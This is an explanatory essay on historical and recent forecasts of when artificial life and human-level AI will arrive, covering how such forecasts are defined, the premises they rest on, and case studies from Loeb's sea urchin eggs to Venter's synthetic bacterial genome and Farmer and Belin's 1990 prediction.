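# Forecasts of when artificial life and artificial minds will arrive, and why they are hard to evaluate

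## What a dated forecast of artificial life or mind consists of

For more than a century, scientists have predicted when people would create artificial life and minds. These timeline forecasts give a year, a range of years, or a probability that the thing will exist by a certain date. Their subjects range from a cell that chemists assemble in a test tube to a computer program that can do any office job.

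Such forecasts are hard to evaluate, partly because it takes so long before anyone can check them. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead. He learned little, partly because forecasters had worded them too vaguely to judge and had rarely put a number on their confidence. Forecasts of life and mind are harder still to evaluate because the forecaster has to assume something about what life or mind is.

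### The targets

Artificial life covers living or lifelike systems that people make from chemicals, in software or as machines. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, call the chemical kind "wet". Researchers in this area make droplets, membranes and other particles that behave somewhat like cells. "Soft" artificial life consists of programs, such as digital organisms that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. "Hard" artificial life consists mostly of robots.

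The most ambitious chemical target is the synthetic cell, a cell assembled from non-living components. The term doesn't cover an existing bacterium with altered or replaced genes. Gershenson and Čejková suggest that a synthetic cell should have a stable membrane that lets some molecules through, a metabolism that uses outside energy to build at least some of the cell's parts, and the ability to grow and to copy itself along with its genetic information.

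Biologists and philosophers have no agreed definition of life, so it would remain unclear whether such a cell was alive. Textbooks usually offer a list of characteristics, as Mariscal observes in *Life*. Langton explains in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* why a list can't settle the question. All ravens are black, but a black thing need not be a raven, and likewise a thing that metabolises, grows and reproduces need not be alive. Langton, who organised the workshop that founded the field in 1987, preferred "animate" as a working term, which allows degrees. A machine that reproduces but neither metabolises nor grows is somewhat animate. This approach is sensible for research but awkward for a forecaster, who has to decide how animate something must be for the forecast to count as fulfilled.

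Artificial minds divide mainly by how they come about. People design the working parts of an engineered mind, such as the handwritten rules of a reasoning program. A grown mind comes out of training, evolution or biological development, without anyone designing it part by part. Langton finds a similar split in the word "make", between people making things by fitting separate pieces together and organisms making more of themselves by dividing and growing. Whole brain emulation would run a mind on a computer by scanning a brain and simulating it in detail. It doesn't fit neatly into either category, because engineers would design the scanner and the simulator, but the mind would be a copy of one that grew.

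Human-level AI is roughly a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do, but forecasters' exact definitions differ. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. They doubt that such a system would be uniformly "human-level", since software already beats people in many fields. The survey of machine-learning researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a definition that many narrow programs could meet together: machines that can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks.

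Muehlhauser gave a much more exact definition in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. The machine has to match the median paid worker in 95 percent of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists. It may take up to six months of training for each job and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker. A machine that replaces someone on $30 an hour could therefore cost $300,000 an hour and still count, though no employer would pay that. Somebody interested in the job market might instead require 70 percent of occupations, allow twelve months of training, and set the same cost as a human worker. Somebody worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and require the level of the 90th-percentile worker at any cost. Those machines could easily arrive years apart. Published forecasts rarely include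 a definition this precise, so two forecasters who give different dates may have different machines in mind.

### Date, confidence and premises

A timeline forecast has a target, a date or range of dates, and a degree of confidence, stated or not. The date depends on three assumptions. The possibility premise is that people can make the thing at all, the route premise is about how they will make it, and the rate premise is about how fast that work will go. For a synthetic cell, a forecaster might assume that the right molecules in the right arrangement are enough for life, that laboratories will make the cell by combining a membrane, a metabolism and a genome that each work separately, and that combining them will take about as long as making the separate parts did.

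Forecasters often leave their assumptions unstated. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend identifying these assumptions, including ones the forecaster was unaware of, because experts who talk past each other about a conclusion may disagree over a single unstated assumption.

A dated forecast needs a route premise even when it leaves the route open. The forecaster still assumes that at least one route will get there in time, and the rate has to be the rate of something. For example, anyone who derives a date for human-level AI from the falling price of computation assumes that computation is what is in short supply. Muehlhauser thinks it is probably easier to predict what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, and that seems right. One can guess the price of computation in twenty years with more confidence than the design of the chips.

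On the rate premise, Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people estimate it fairly well. Video games, for example, often miss their release dates, but rarely by absurd margins. Insight is harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and was still unproved when they wrote. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a major problem, and a date for an insight would need much wider error bars than a date for grind. An insight into life or mind is even harder to forecast, because with the Riemann hypothesis everyone at least knew what was missing. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that a forecast from grind deserves trust only if the forecaster has made a good case that grind will be enough, a step many forecasters skip.

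Resolving a forecast means deciding, under stated criteria, whether it came true. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten of the things they call 70 percent likely happen. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill because, as Muehlhauser points out, anyone can achieve it by giving a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads. To show skill, a forecaster has to be more accurate than a baseline, which is a simple method such as extending a trend. If a forecaster gives no probability, nobody can check calibration or compute a measure of accuracy such as the Brier score.

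### Mechanism and the pattern view

Most people who accept the possibility premise lean on two philosophical positions, often without naming them.

Mechanism is the position that living things and minds are physical machinery. Chalmers argues that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a system of law-governed parts that interact in a law-governed way. The historical opponent of mechanism is vitalism, which held that matter could not explain movement, perception, development or life (Bechtel and Richardson, 1998, *Vitalism*). The embryologist Hans Driesch, for example, held that an additional entity, an "entelechy", controls the processes in an organism. Hardly any scientists are vitalists now. Vitalism did not always rule out making life, however. *Man Made* (Ball, 2016) describes an older version in which the vital force belonged to matter itself, so someone with the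 right ingredients might hope to make life.

For minds, the corresponding objection comes from dualists, who think that something nonphysical affects the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this and suspects that people could emulate such a process even if it existed, but he doesn't regard the question as settled.

Mechanism also gives only limited support to forecasts about computers. The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is mechanical but thinks it depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, mechanism is true and every forecast of a human-like mind in an ordinary computer is false. Chalmers replies that engineers could build artificial systems that use the same quantum processes. Artificial minds would then still be possible, but they would arrive by a different route and presumably at a different date.

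The pattern view is that only the organisation of the material matters. Langton writes that life could occur in other physical stuff and that "the material just needs to be organized in the right way." Philosophers of mind call the corresponding thesis multiple realizability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam argued for it in 1967 by comparing animals. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, yet their nervous systems differ a good deal, so pain is unlikely to be one particular physical-chemical state. Functionalists go on to define pain by its causes and effects, much as a mousetrap can be defined as whatever catches mice. They say pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to crying out, nursing the wound and wanting relief.

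One reply to Putnam is that pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid. This need not be a problem for a forecaster, because pain could then be a third state in machines. Another reply is more of a problem, because neuroscientists routinely assume that different species share the same underlying neural mechanisms, and their methods depend on this assumption. If they are right, the animals Putnam cites differ less than they appear to, and are poor evidence that silicon would work as well as neurons.

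John Searle objects that a machine could simulate a brain and still have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on settling the question because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Forecasters can do the same. Someone who predicts a machine that does certain jobs needs the pattern view to hold only for abilities, while predicting a conscious machine requires the much larger assumption that it holds for consciousness too.

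The dispute exists for life too. Bedau notes in a handbook chapter that some researchers consider the best artificial-life software genuinely alive, while others ridicule the idea that a computer simulation could be. How much this matters to a forecast depends on the medium. Someone forecasting a living program needs the pattern view in full, but someone forecasting a synthetic cell can rely on mechanism instead, because the cell would be made of the same materials as natural cells, including lipids, proteins and DNA.

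### The argument from existence

A shorter argument for the possibility premise is that natural processes produced cells and brains without foresight, so people, who have foresight, can presumably produce them too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any engineer managed it.

As evidence of bare possibility this is strong. Trouble starts when someone wants a date from it. Shulman and Bostrom write out the steps for intelligence:

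1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Shulman and Bostrom grant the first and last steps and question the other two. The third depends on optimism about engineers, which needs support from something other than evolution. The second runs into a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, everyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it did evolve, so we can't tell from our own existence whether it evolved easily or by a freak accident. The same holds for the origin of life. Shulman and Bostrom don't think this defeats the argument. They find that the objection loses all or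 a moderate part of its force, depending on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. The details of the evolutionary record also rule out many particular ways in which intelligence might have been hard to evolve.

Even if every step is granted, the conclusion is still only "before too long". Chalmers, whose own version ends in "before long", stipulates that the phrase means "within centuries", and he says outright that his arguments do not show how AI will first come about. He also adds "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Nature's timetable does not settle the date either, since nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years and nobody proposes that as the schedule for engineers. Engineers should be faster, but how much faster is the rate premise, which does not follow from mechanism, the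 pattern view or the existence of brains.

### One sentence taken apart

Suppose someone writes in 2026 that "a thinking machine will be built within thirty years".

The target of a forecast that a "thinking" machine will be "built" by a given year can be ambiguous. If "thinking" means doing paid intellectual work, a definition like Muehlhauser's would let people resolve the forecast by testing machines at jobs. If it means conscious thought, good performance at those jobs would not settle the question for someone who agrees with Searle. "Built" is also unclear. It suggests an engineered mind, so a strict reader could refuse to count a copied brain or a network that learned everything in training. It also doesn't specify whether a single ruinously expensive prototype would count.

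The phrase "within thirty years" is ambiguous. When Armstrong and Sotala reduced published predictions to single dates, they had to ask whether this phrase gave a range or an end-date. They used the midpoint for ranges, so a forecast made in 2026 would be dated 2041 if the phrase is read as a range and 2056 if it is read as an end-date.

The missing confidence level makes a bigger difference. Suppose the chance of success, p, is the same every year. If the writer is 90 percent sure of success within 30 years, then 1 − (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.9, so p is about 7.4 percent and the chance of success reaches 50 percent after only nine years, in 2035. If the writer is only 50 percent sure, p is about 2.3 percent, and the chance of success reaches 50 percent in 2056 and 90 percent in about 2126. Real progress won't have a constant yearly chance, but two writers with these different levels of confidence would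 still expect very different timelines despite having written the same sentence.

A dated forecast also rests on premises, which vary with the method the forecaster expects to succeed. Someone who expects brain emulation must assume mechanism, the pattern view at least for abilities, and some rate of improvement in scanners and computers. Someone who expects programmers to write the machine's rules by hand can ignore scanners but must assume that people will work out how thinking works, which seems to require insight more than steady effort. Both may also assume, as most people would without saying so, that no war or ban will interfere.

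If a forecast states only that a thinking machine will exist by 2056, and none does, nobody can tell from the forecast which assumption was wrong. A forecast could instead give a 50 percent chance by 2056, through brain emulation, provided that scanning gets faster at a specified rate. Anyone could then check in 2036 whether scanning was improving at that rate.

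## Dates for making a living cell from chemicals

In 1899 the physiologist Jacques Loeb, of the University of Chicago, got sea urchin eggs to develop without sperm, and newspapers wrongly hailed him as a creator of life. Loeb did believe that people could make life from dead matter, and he thought carefully about how anyone would recognise success, but he didn't say when it would happen. About a century later, researchers whose laboratories were working on the problem began to give dates.

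### Loeb's sea urchin eggs

Unfertilized sea urchin eggs soon die. Earlier experimenters had made them divide a little, but got only abnormal masses of cells. Elliott's *On the Nature of the Process of Fertilization* describes how Loeb got further at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. He put the eggs in a mixture of seawater and magnesium chloride solution for two hours, washed them and returned them to ordinary seawater. Some became hollow balls of cells, and some of those developed into plutei, swimming larvae that were the most advanced stage anyone could then raise in a laboratory.

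Loeb at first failed to repeat this in California, then discovered that the salts he had used at Woods Hole were mislabeled. The method worked again once he corrected the amounts. *The Mechanistic Conception of Life* (Loeb, 1912) reports that sugar worked as well as salt, as long as it made the seawater concentrated enough. By 1912 he had also added a step in which he soaked the eggs in weak butyric acid for a minute or two, which made them form the same membrane that forms when a sperm enters.

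So chemicals had replaced the sperm. The egg was already a living cell, and Loeb concluded that it contained everything essential for a larva.

Newspapers described Loeb's work differently. *Creating "life" in the laboratory* (Rensberger, 2024) dates a Boston Herald headline beginning "Creation of Life" to 26 November 1899. The Chicago Tribune's headline was milder, "Science Nears the Secret of Life". In *Artificial Parthenogenesis* (1900), the Journal of the American Medical Association complained of sensational accounts. But it also repeated a reporter's claim that Loeb had said one could already see ahead to the day when a scientist would watch chemicals in a test tube form a substance that lives, moves and reproduces. Even if Loeb said exactly that, he didn't say how far off that day was.

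Someone asked Frank Lillie, a zoologist at Chicago, how long it would take to reproduce vertebrates artificially. Lillie replied by asking when people would discover the North Pole, and said the solution was extremely remote. About ten years later, Eugène Bataillon started frog eggs developing by pricking them with a needle. Lillie was too pessimistic, but the task he was judging was much easier than making a cell.

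In *The Dynamics of Living Matter* (1906), Loeb wrote that "we cannot form a definite plan" for turning dead matter into living matter, because nobody had yet observed this happen in an experiment. But he saw no reason to call the task impossible, since plants and animals do it whenever they grow and their chemistry doesn't differ in principle from that of dead things. He wanted younger researchers to realise that "experimental abiogenesis", or making life from non-life in the laboratory, was the goal of biology. His argument supports the possibility of making life but gives no method and no basis for estimating a date. In 1912 he still allowed for failure, writing that biologists must either produce living matter or find out why they can't.

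Loeb was much more definite about what would count. The product had to develop, grow and reproduce. Synthetic proteins or round, cell-like granules in gelatine were not enough. This mattered at the time because the French physicist Stéphane Leduc was growing shapes that resembled fungi, plants and sea urchins from mixtures such as calcium nitrate and sodium silicate. Deichmann's *"Engineering" life, mechanistic biology, and basic biological principles* recounts Loeb's objection that these growths lacked the chemical synthesis typical of living things. In 1909 he wrote that anyone who claimed to have made living matter had to show, at a minimum, nuclear material that "acts as a ferment for its own synthesis". Nuclear material was roughly what we would now call DNA and its attached proteins, and "ferment" then meant an enzyme.

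### The dates of the 2000s

In 1964 a panel of experts forecast when artificial life would arrive, but forecasters in the 2000s could base their dates on laboratory programmes. These programmes took two approaches, which the biophysicist Marileen Dogterom describes in *What Kind of Artificial Life is in our Future?*, Brown's write-up of a round-table discussion. "Top-down" researchers start with a living cell and change its genome until it becomes a different kind of cell, while "bottom-up" researchers start with molecules and try to combine them into a cell.

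In PBS's *Artificial Life: Expert Q&A* (2005), a reader asked David Deamer, a biochemist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, how long it would be until artificial life arrived. He replied that it depended on the definition. Taking a bacterial cell apart and putting it back together as a simplified organism "might happen in the next ten years". Starting from components such as amino acids, sugars and lipids was "a long way off". His only reason for thinking this second task possible was that life seems to have begun that way nearly four billion years ago. Deamer sensibly didn't use this argument from existence to predict a date.

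His later statements are harder to reconcile. In an undated Newsweek interview, quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor David W. Deamer*, he said that someone would create "life from nonlife" within "the next decade or so". But *Synthetic biology yields clues to evolution and the origin of life*, from his university, UC Santa Cruz, described the field as still a long way from assembling living cells from scratch, and reported only that he was optimistic it would happen eventually. The statements are consistent if "life from nonlife" allows parts taken from dead bacteria. He had said in 2005 that the first artificial life would use such parts, but a Newsweek reader couldn't have known that.

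The best-known date for the bottom-up route comes from Borenstein (2007), in *Scientists around the world in race to create artificial life*, an Associated Press report of 20 August 2007. He wrote that experts, whom he did not name, expected an announcement within "three to 10 years" from someone working on "wet artificial life". The next paragraph quotes the philosopher Mark Bedau, then chief operating officer of a company in the race. Bedau's quoted words contain no date, though readers could easily credit it to him because of where the quotation appears. The Washington Times shortened the report's opening, and its version attributes the forecast to the "handful of scientists" trying to create life instead of to outside experts.

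Bedau's list of hurdles resembles Gershenson and Čejková's requirements for a synthetic cell, and specifies that the genetic system must be able to mutate. Jack Szostak of Harvard Medical School predicted that within six months there would be evidence that the membrane was "not a big problem". He hoped that researchers could then add the building blocks of DNA in the right proportions and let evolution take over. "We aren't smart enough to design things," he said. If he was right, the date depended on how quickly evolution would find a working system in a test tube, which nobody had measured.

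Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to read the human genome, gave much earlier dates for the top-down route. In October 2007 he told the Guardian that he had built a synthetic chromosome. The resulting story, reposted as *Artificial Life In The Lab, Coming Soon* (2007), reported that he was about to announce the first new artificial life form within weeks, perhaps as early as the following Monday. Early in 2008 Manier, of the Chicago Tribune, reported that Venter's team hoped for a synthetic organism by the end of the year. In the summer of 2009 Venter told The Times that, assuming no errors, "we should have the first synthetic species by the end of the year". Discover's *Synthetic Life By the Year's End?* repeated the forecast and reminded readers of his habit of making big promises. The following March, Khan (2010) wrote in *Whatever happened to "synthetic life"?* that he seemed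 to have been hearing "wait 6 months" since the beginning of 2008.

Two months later the cell arrived.

### What the Venter institute delivered

In the first step, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute transplanted the genome of one species of bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*, into a related one, *Mycoplasma capricolum*, which then turned into *M. mycoides*. The second step was to synthesise a complete bacterial genome, that of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, from laboratory chemicals. The institute's *Venter Institute Scientists Create First Synthetic Bacterial Genome* announced this in 2008 and said the remaining step was to transplant a synthetic genome into a cell and "boot up" the cell.

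Transplanting the synthetic genome into a bacterium turned out to be the hard part. The team had assembled the genome in yeast, so it lacked the chemical tags, called methyl groups, that bacteria put on their own DNA. The receiving bacterium destroyed the untagged genome as foreign DNA. In 2009 the researchers moved a natural genome into yeast, altered it there, added the tags and transplanted it successfully. Venter made his end-of-year forecast alongside this result, which had removed the last known obstacle.

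In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute combined the steps. According to Ball, the team chemically built an entire genome, modelled on that of *M. mycoides* with some sequences added and others left out, and inserted it into cells of a closely related species whose own DNA they had removed. The cells worked just as well with the new DNA. *First Self-Replicating Synthetic Bacterial Cell Constructed*, from the institute, called this the final stage of a nearly 15-year process.

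Measured against that result, the 2009 forecast was about five months late and the 2008 forecast about seventeen months late. The result forecast "within weeks" in October 2007 took more than two and a half years. The researchers made all three forecasts when most of a long project was already done, yet the remaining work took at least twice as long as the last two forecasts allowed. Still, these are errors of grind, in Armstrong and Sotala's sense, because the researchers knew the remaining steps and one of them proved harder than it looked.

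Next the institute removed genes until the cells could no longer function, to find out which ones a cell needs. By 2016 it had a bacterium with 473 genes, fewer than any free-living organism known in nature, and a genome of 531,560 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Nobody knew what 149 of those genes did, according to proto.life's 2018 report *Inside the Race to Build Life From Scratch*. Some of the essential genes had also been hard to identify. Venter mentions one that seemed dispensable until it proved necessary for another gene to work.

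This route was comparatively quick in good part because the team had a working natural genome to copy. The team could include the 149 mystery genes, nearly a third of the total, without understanding what they did.

### Whether a new genome makes a new cell

The same fact is the main objection to calling the result artificial life, because critics think a builder has to know what the parts do. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls it "heroic work" that doesn't really count. The biochemist Kate Adamala compares it to copying out *One Hundred Years of Solitude* word for word. She could say she had written the novel, but she wouldn't understand how.

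Another objection is that the rest of the cell was not synthetic. Jef Boeke, who leads a project to synthesise the yeast genome, compares the genome to software and the cell to the computer. His group, like Venter's, always starts with a working cell, so he refuses to call his own creations synthetic cells and calls them "cells with a synthetic genome". His term is better, because the membrane, enzymes and protein-making machinery of Venter's 2010 cell all came from a living bacterium, which had inherited them from its parent.

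There is still a case for calling these cells synthetic. The transplant experiments changed one species into another, so the genome evidently determines what the cell becomes. As the cell grows and divides, it replaces the inherited parts with new ones made according to the synthetic genome, and after enough generations hardly anything of the original bacterium remains. Venter also thinks the purists' standard is unreachable. "Everything is cheating to some extent," he says. People who build cells will always use some existing molecules, just as bakers who bake "from scratch" buy flour and sugar.

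He is right that there is no sharp line between ingredients and parts, but buying ingredients is still different from taking a living cell and replacing its genome. The bacterium that received the genome could already do nearly everything that a bottom-up researcher is trying to get molecules to do.

Deichmann sees the 2010 cell as fulfilling, about a hundred years later, Loeb's idea that synthesising life must begin with the genetic material. This fairly describes the route, but the cell falls short of Loeb's 1909 test, which required material that acts as an enzyme for its own synthesis. DNA needs proteins to copy it, and in 2010 the host cell supplied the first of those proteins.

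Whether each forecast came true depends on exactly what the forecaster promised. Venter promised a "synthetic species" and delivered something that fits the phrase, but late. Deamer's ten years for a reassembled, simplified bacterium ran out in October 2015. The 473-gene cell came five months later. It was simplified, but nobody had taken a whole cell apart and put it back together, so one could call the forecast a near miss or a miss. The Associated Press forecast was about life "from scratch", and its ten years ended in August 2017. When proto.life surveyed the field the next year, the groups working from components had made parts of cells but not a whole cell.

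### What a cell from components still needs

Membranes have been the easy part of making a cell. Deamer's essay *First Life and Next Life* (MIT Technology Review, 2009) explains why. Lecithin, a fatty substance from egg yolk, forms hollow spheres in water on its own, and so do much simpler fatty acids. Deamer also got such spheres from material in a meteorite. Drying and rewetting the spheres with proteins or DNA traps about half of these large molecules inside, a procedure he thinks is easy enough for a high-school science fair.

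Making proteins inside such a sphere is harder, but Vincent Noireaux and Albert Libchaber of Rockefeller University did it in 2004 using the contents of broken-up *E. coli* bacteria. They enclosed this material in artificial membranes, along with the genetic instructions for two proteins. It included ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. The capsules took in nutrients and produced both proteins for up to four days, but they couldn't grow or reproduce. Ribosomes are partly protein, so a cell that keeps dividing has to use its ribosomes to make parts for new ones, or its descendants will run out of them.

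Copying the genes raises a similar problem, because proteins copy DNA and DNA carries the instructions for those proteins. One solution is RNA, a relative of DNA that can both carry information and speed up reactions. Deamer's best example in 2005 was an RNA molecule from David Bartel's group that could copy a stretch of 14 units, far short of copying itself. A self-copying RNA would come closer to Loeb's 1909 condition than the Venter institute's cells do.

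Evolution can improve RNA, which is presumably why Szostak wanted to rely on it. In 1993 he and Bartel started with trillions of random RNA molecules, each about 300 units long. They picked out the few that could join two strands, multiplied them and repeated the process. After ten rounds the reaction ran seven million times faster than it does unaided. However, the experimenters chose which molecules to keep and used ready-made enzymes to multiply them, whereas a protocell would have to do its own copying.

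Metabolism also depends on the membrane. Living cells store much of their energy by keeping ions more concentrated on one side of the membrane, so the membrane has to hold ions back while letting nutrients in. Finally, the cell has to divide, and each half needs a copy of the genes and enough of its other components.

All of these processes have to be coordinated. If the membrane grows faster than the cell's contents, the contents become diluted. If the cell divides before it has copied its genes, one half gets none. The DNA also has to produce the right proteins at the right time and place. Dogterom says that biologists understand individual proteins well but are only starting to link them into larger systems. They don't know the order in which some reactions should happen, or whether the inside of the cell needs a particular spatial arrangement.

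Progress on the separate parts is therefore a poor guide to the date. In early 2006 The Scientist's *Artificial life is closer to reality than you think* reported that researchers had made membranes filled with ten of the twelve elements needed for an artificial cell. Twelve years later Adamala told proto.life that researchers still lacked a way to combine all the subsystems into a whole. The count of elements left out this step, which turned out to matter most, so anyone extrapolating from it would have predicted a cell within a few years.

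### Five years, a thousand years or never

In 2018 proto.life found estimates for "true artificial life" that ranged from five years to 1,000 years to never. It attributed the range to different definitions of success, and the examples in its report mostly support this explanation.

For some researchers, success means making useful organisms with new combinations of hundreds of genes. This was clearly within reach by 2018. Groups had rebuilt six of yeast's 16 chromosomes. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, had helped make an *E. coli* strain with 321 changes that help it resist viruses, and he expected virus-resistant pig cells in three to ten years. Much of the remaining obstacle was price, which gives forecasters something measurable to work with. Synthesising DNA cost about a dollar per base pair, so a single copy of the 473-gene genome cost more than half a million dollars. Venter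 wanted the price to fall tenfold so that laboratories could test many designs at once.

The purists wanted a working cell made entirely from chemically synthesised molecules. It had to reproduce, run its own metabolism and adapt to its environment, and scientists had to understand what every gene did. Because the last condition depends on what scientists know, it could delay the date by decades even if a cell that met all the other conditions already existed.

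Differing definitions probably don't explain the whole spread. Endy spoke of "ambiguity in the community regarding what is possible", so some of those who said "never" may have doubted that such a cell is possible. Because proto.life did not match the numbers to people or definitions, nobody can tell whether they did, or whether the five-year estimate, which pointed to 2023, was right.

Dogterom's forecast, from about the same time, is more useful because she said what her cell would do. It would turn food into energy, use that energy to build complex molecules, pass on the information for its proteins through DNA, grow, and reproduce. She thought this was "a decade or more" away. She was then leading a ten-year, $25 million Dutch programme to build such a cell, so the lower end of her estimate roughly matched the length of the grant.

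Her list doesn't include evolution, and she remarked that synthetic cells might never become sophisticated enough to mutate. A cell that met her three conditions might satisfy Loeb, who asked in 1906 for development, growth and reproduction, but it could fail Bedau's requirement that the genetic system be able to mutate. Adamala expected that systems would fairly soon copy themselves, evolve and maintain their own metabolism, but she did not expect her colleagues to agree on whether those systems were alive.

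The other weakness of forecasting "a decade or more" is that the forecast can turn out wrong only if the cell comes early. Church used the same phrase in 2018 for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Viruses, predators and enzymes would not recognise such organisms, and Church looked forward to uses such as cotton and wood that don't rot. Researchers can't use the Venter institute's shortcut, because no living mirror cell exists to receive a mirror genome, so they would probably have to build at least the first cell from components. Church's earliest date for a mirror cell was about the same as Dogterom's for an ordinary one, although a mirror cell needs everything an ordinary cell does plus a supply of mirror-image parts.

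In December 2024 Church, Venter, Adamala and 35 other scientists publicly warned against making mirror bacteria, because immune systems and natural predators might be unable to stop them. They judged that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. The earliest date was now about six years later than in the forecast Church had made six years before. That date also depended on whether researchers would heed the warning.

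## Dates for living programs and self-reproducing machines

Getting a cell made from components to copy itself has proved very hard. Programs copy themselves easily, and by the late 1980s computer viruses were spreading between floppy disks. Anyone who forecasts a living program therefore has to decide what it needs, besides the ability to copy itself, to count as alive.

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted in 1990 that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years, or between 2040 and 2090. Their paper, *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, was written for a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. People would design the first organisms, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin expected the organisms to be alive "under any reasonable definition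 of the word".

Gell-Mann had asked the speakers where their work would lead in fifty to a hundred years, so the range probably came from his question. The paper also argues for a narrower date, the middle of the 21st century.

### Eight marks of life and the computer virus

Biologists have only one example of life to study, because everything alive on Earth depends on the same DNA and protein machinery, so nobody knows which of its features all life must have. Farmer and Belin couldn't find a single property that separates living things from everything else. Crystals and garbage dumps grow without being alive, and mules are alive but can't reproduce. Farmer and Belin settled for a list of eight marks of life, which they called incomplete and imprecise, and compared the computer virus with it.

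| Mark of life | What it means | The computer virus in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | The arrangement matters, and the particular atoms don't | Is a pattern on a disk or in memory |
| Self-reproduction | The organism, or at least its relatives, can reproduce | Copies itself to other computers |
| Stored self-description | The organism contains a description of itself, as in DNA | Stores its own code |
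| Metabolism | The organism turns outside matter and energy into its own pattern and activities | Uses the computer's electricity, much as a biological virus uses its host |
| Interaction with the environment | The organism responds to changes or anticipates them | Detects changes in the computer and responds by copying itself |
| Interdependent parts | Breaking the organism up can kill it | Stops working if someone erases part of its code |
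| Stability | The organism keeps its form despite small disturbances | Survives slight electrical noise, but rarely a change to its code |
| Capacity to evolve | The lineage changes over generations | Changes mainly when programmers rewrite it |

The virus meets the first six criteria and possibly fails the last two. Farmer and Belin concluded that it was not fully alive. Like Langton, they thought of life as a matter of degree. They also expected somebody to eventually create a virus that could evolve far beyond its original form.

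The last two marks are hard to combine. A lineage can evolve only if its members change and survive enough of those changes. Farmer and Belin thought the main problem for the field was making self-copying patterns robust enough to become steadily more complex.

### Machines that copy themselves

The theory of self-copying machines was about forty years old by then. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted machines complex enough to solve difficult scientific problems, and he noticed that some living things have descendants more complex than themselves. But building a machine that could copy itself seemed to pose a logical problem. The machine would need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on forever.

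Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, describe the solution he had reached by 1948. His machine carries a tape that describes the machine but not the tape, and it reproduces in two steps:

1. A building unit treats the tape as instructions and builds a second machine.
2. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the second machine gets the duplicate.

A control unit coordinates the steps. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the machine copies it. Offspring inherit any random change to the tape, so these machines could evolve. Cells also read DNA as instructions and copy it, but von Neumann worked out his design some years before biologists knew how DNA is copied.

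The only self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann designed in detail was for an imaginary world, a grid of squares that change state according to the states of their neighbours. One machine and its tape took up about 200,000 squares, and about forty years passed before anyone ran even a simplified version on a computer. The design left out fuel and repairs. It showed that self-reproduction was logically possible, which supports the premise that artificial life is possible, but it gave no basis for estimating how long a physical machine would take to build.

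Nils Aall Barricelli, a physics lecturer from Oslo, studied evolution more directly, in experiments he began in 1953 on the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. His world was a ring of 512 squares, some of which held whole numbers that could copy themselves into other squares. When he changed the rules so that each number needed another to reproduce, groups of numbers appeared that could reproduce only together, and some were parasites. But after a few hundred generations a single kind of group would fill the world and change would stop. Barricelli kept evolution going for longer by giving parts of the world slightly different rules and by swapping sections between parallel runs, although it had slowed by the time he stopped at generation 5,000.

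A NASA study from the early 1980s examined metal machines that could copy themselves. As Farmer and Belin describe it, NASA would land 100 metric tons of material on the Moon. The machines would mine aluminium and use some of it to make spare parts and copies of themselves. They would catapult the rest into orbit between the Earth and the Moon, as material for a space station. The plan is appealing because the number of machines can keep doubling. If everything worked, ten doublings would turn the first 100 tons into more than 100,000 tons of machinery.

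Farmer and Belin used the lunar factory as an example of why people would want artificial life. The example only partly fits, because the factory has to reproduce but doesn't need to evolve, and its owner would want every copy to be identical. Taylor and Dorin point out that people who work on self-copying factories usually see evolution as a danger, since the machines might develop abilities that their designers didn't expect.

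### Why the middle of the century

Farmer and Belin say that the easy answer to when artificial life will arrive is that "it has already happened", because computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms exist. They admit that both need people to create them, but reply that many natural organisms can't live without other organisms either. By mid-century they expected a stronger form of artificial life, with all the rich possibilities of natural life.

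They gave two reasons for that date. First, they thought economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable, whether or not anyone studied it as a science. Second, they thought only a few conceptual breakthroughs were missing. They expected computers to be powerful enough in time, so the breakthroughs would have to be in software. Programs would have to learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in situations that nobody had fully specified.

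Farmer and Belin also conceded that they might be wrong about the breakthroughs, and that artificial life could take much longer if it required a long series of piecemeal, specialised discoveries.

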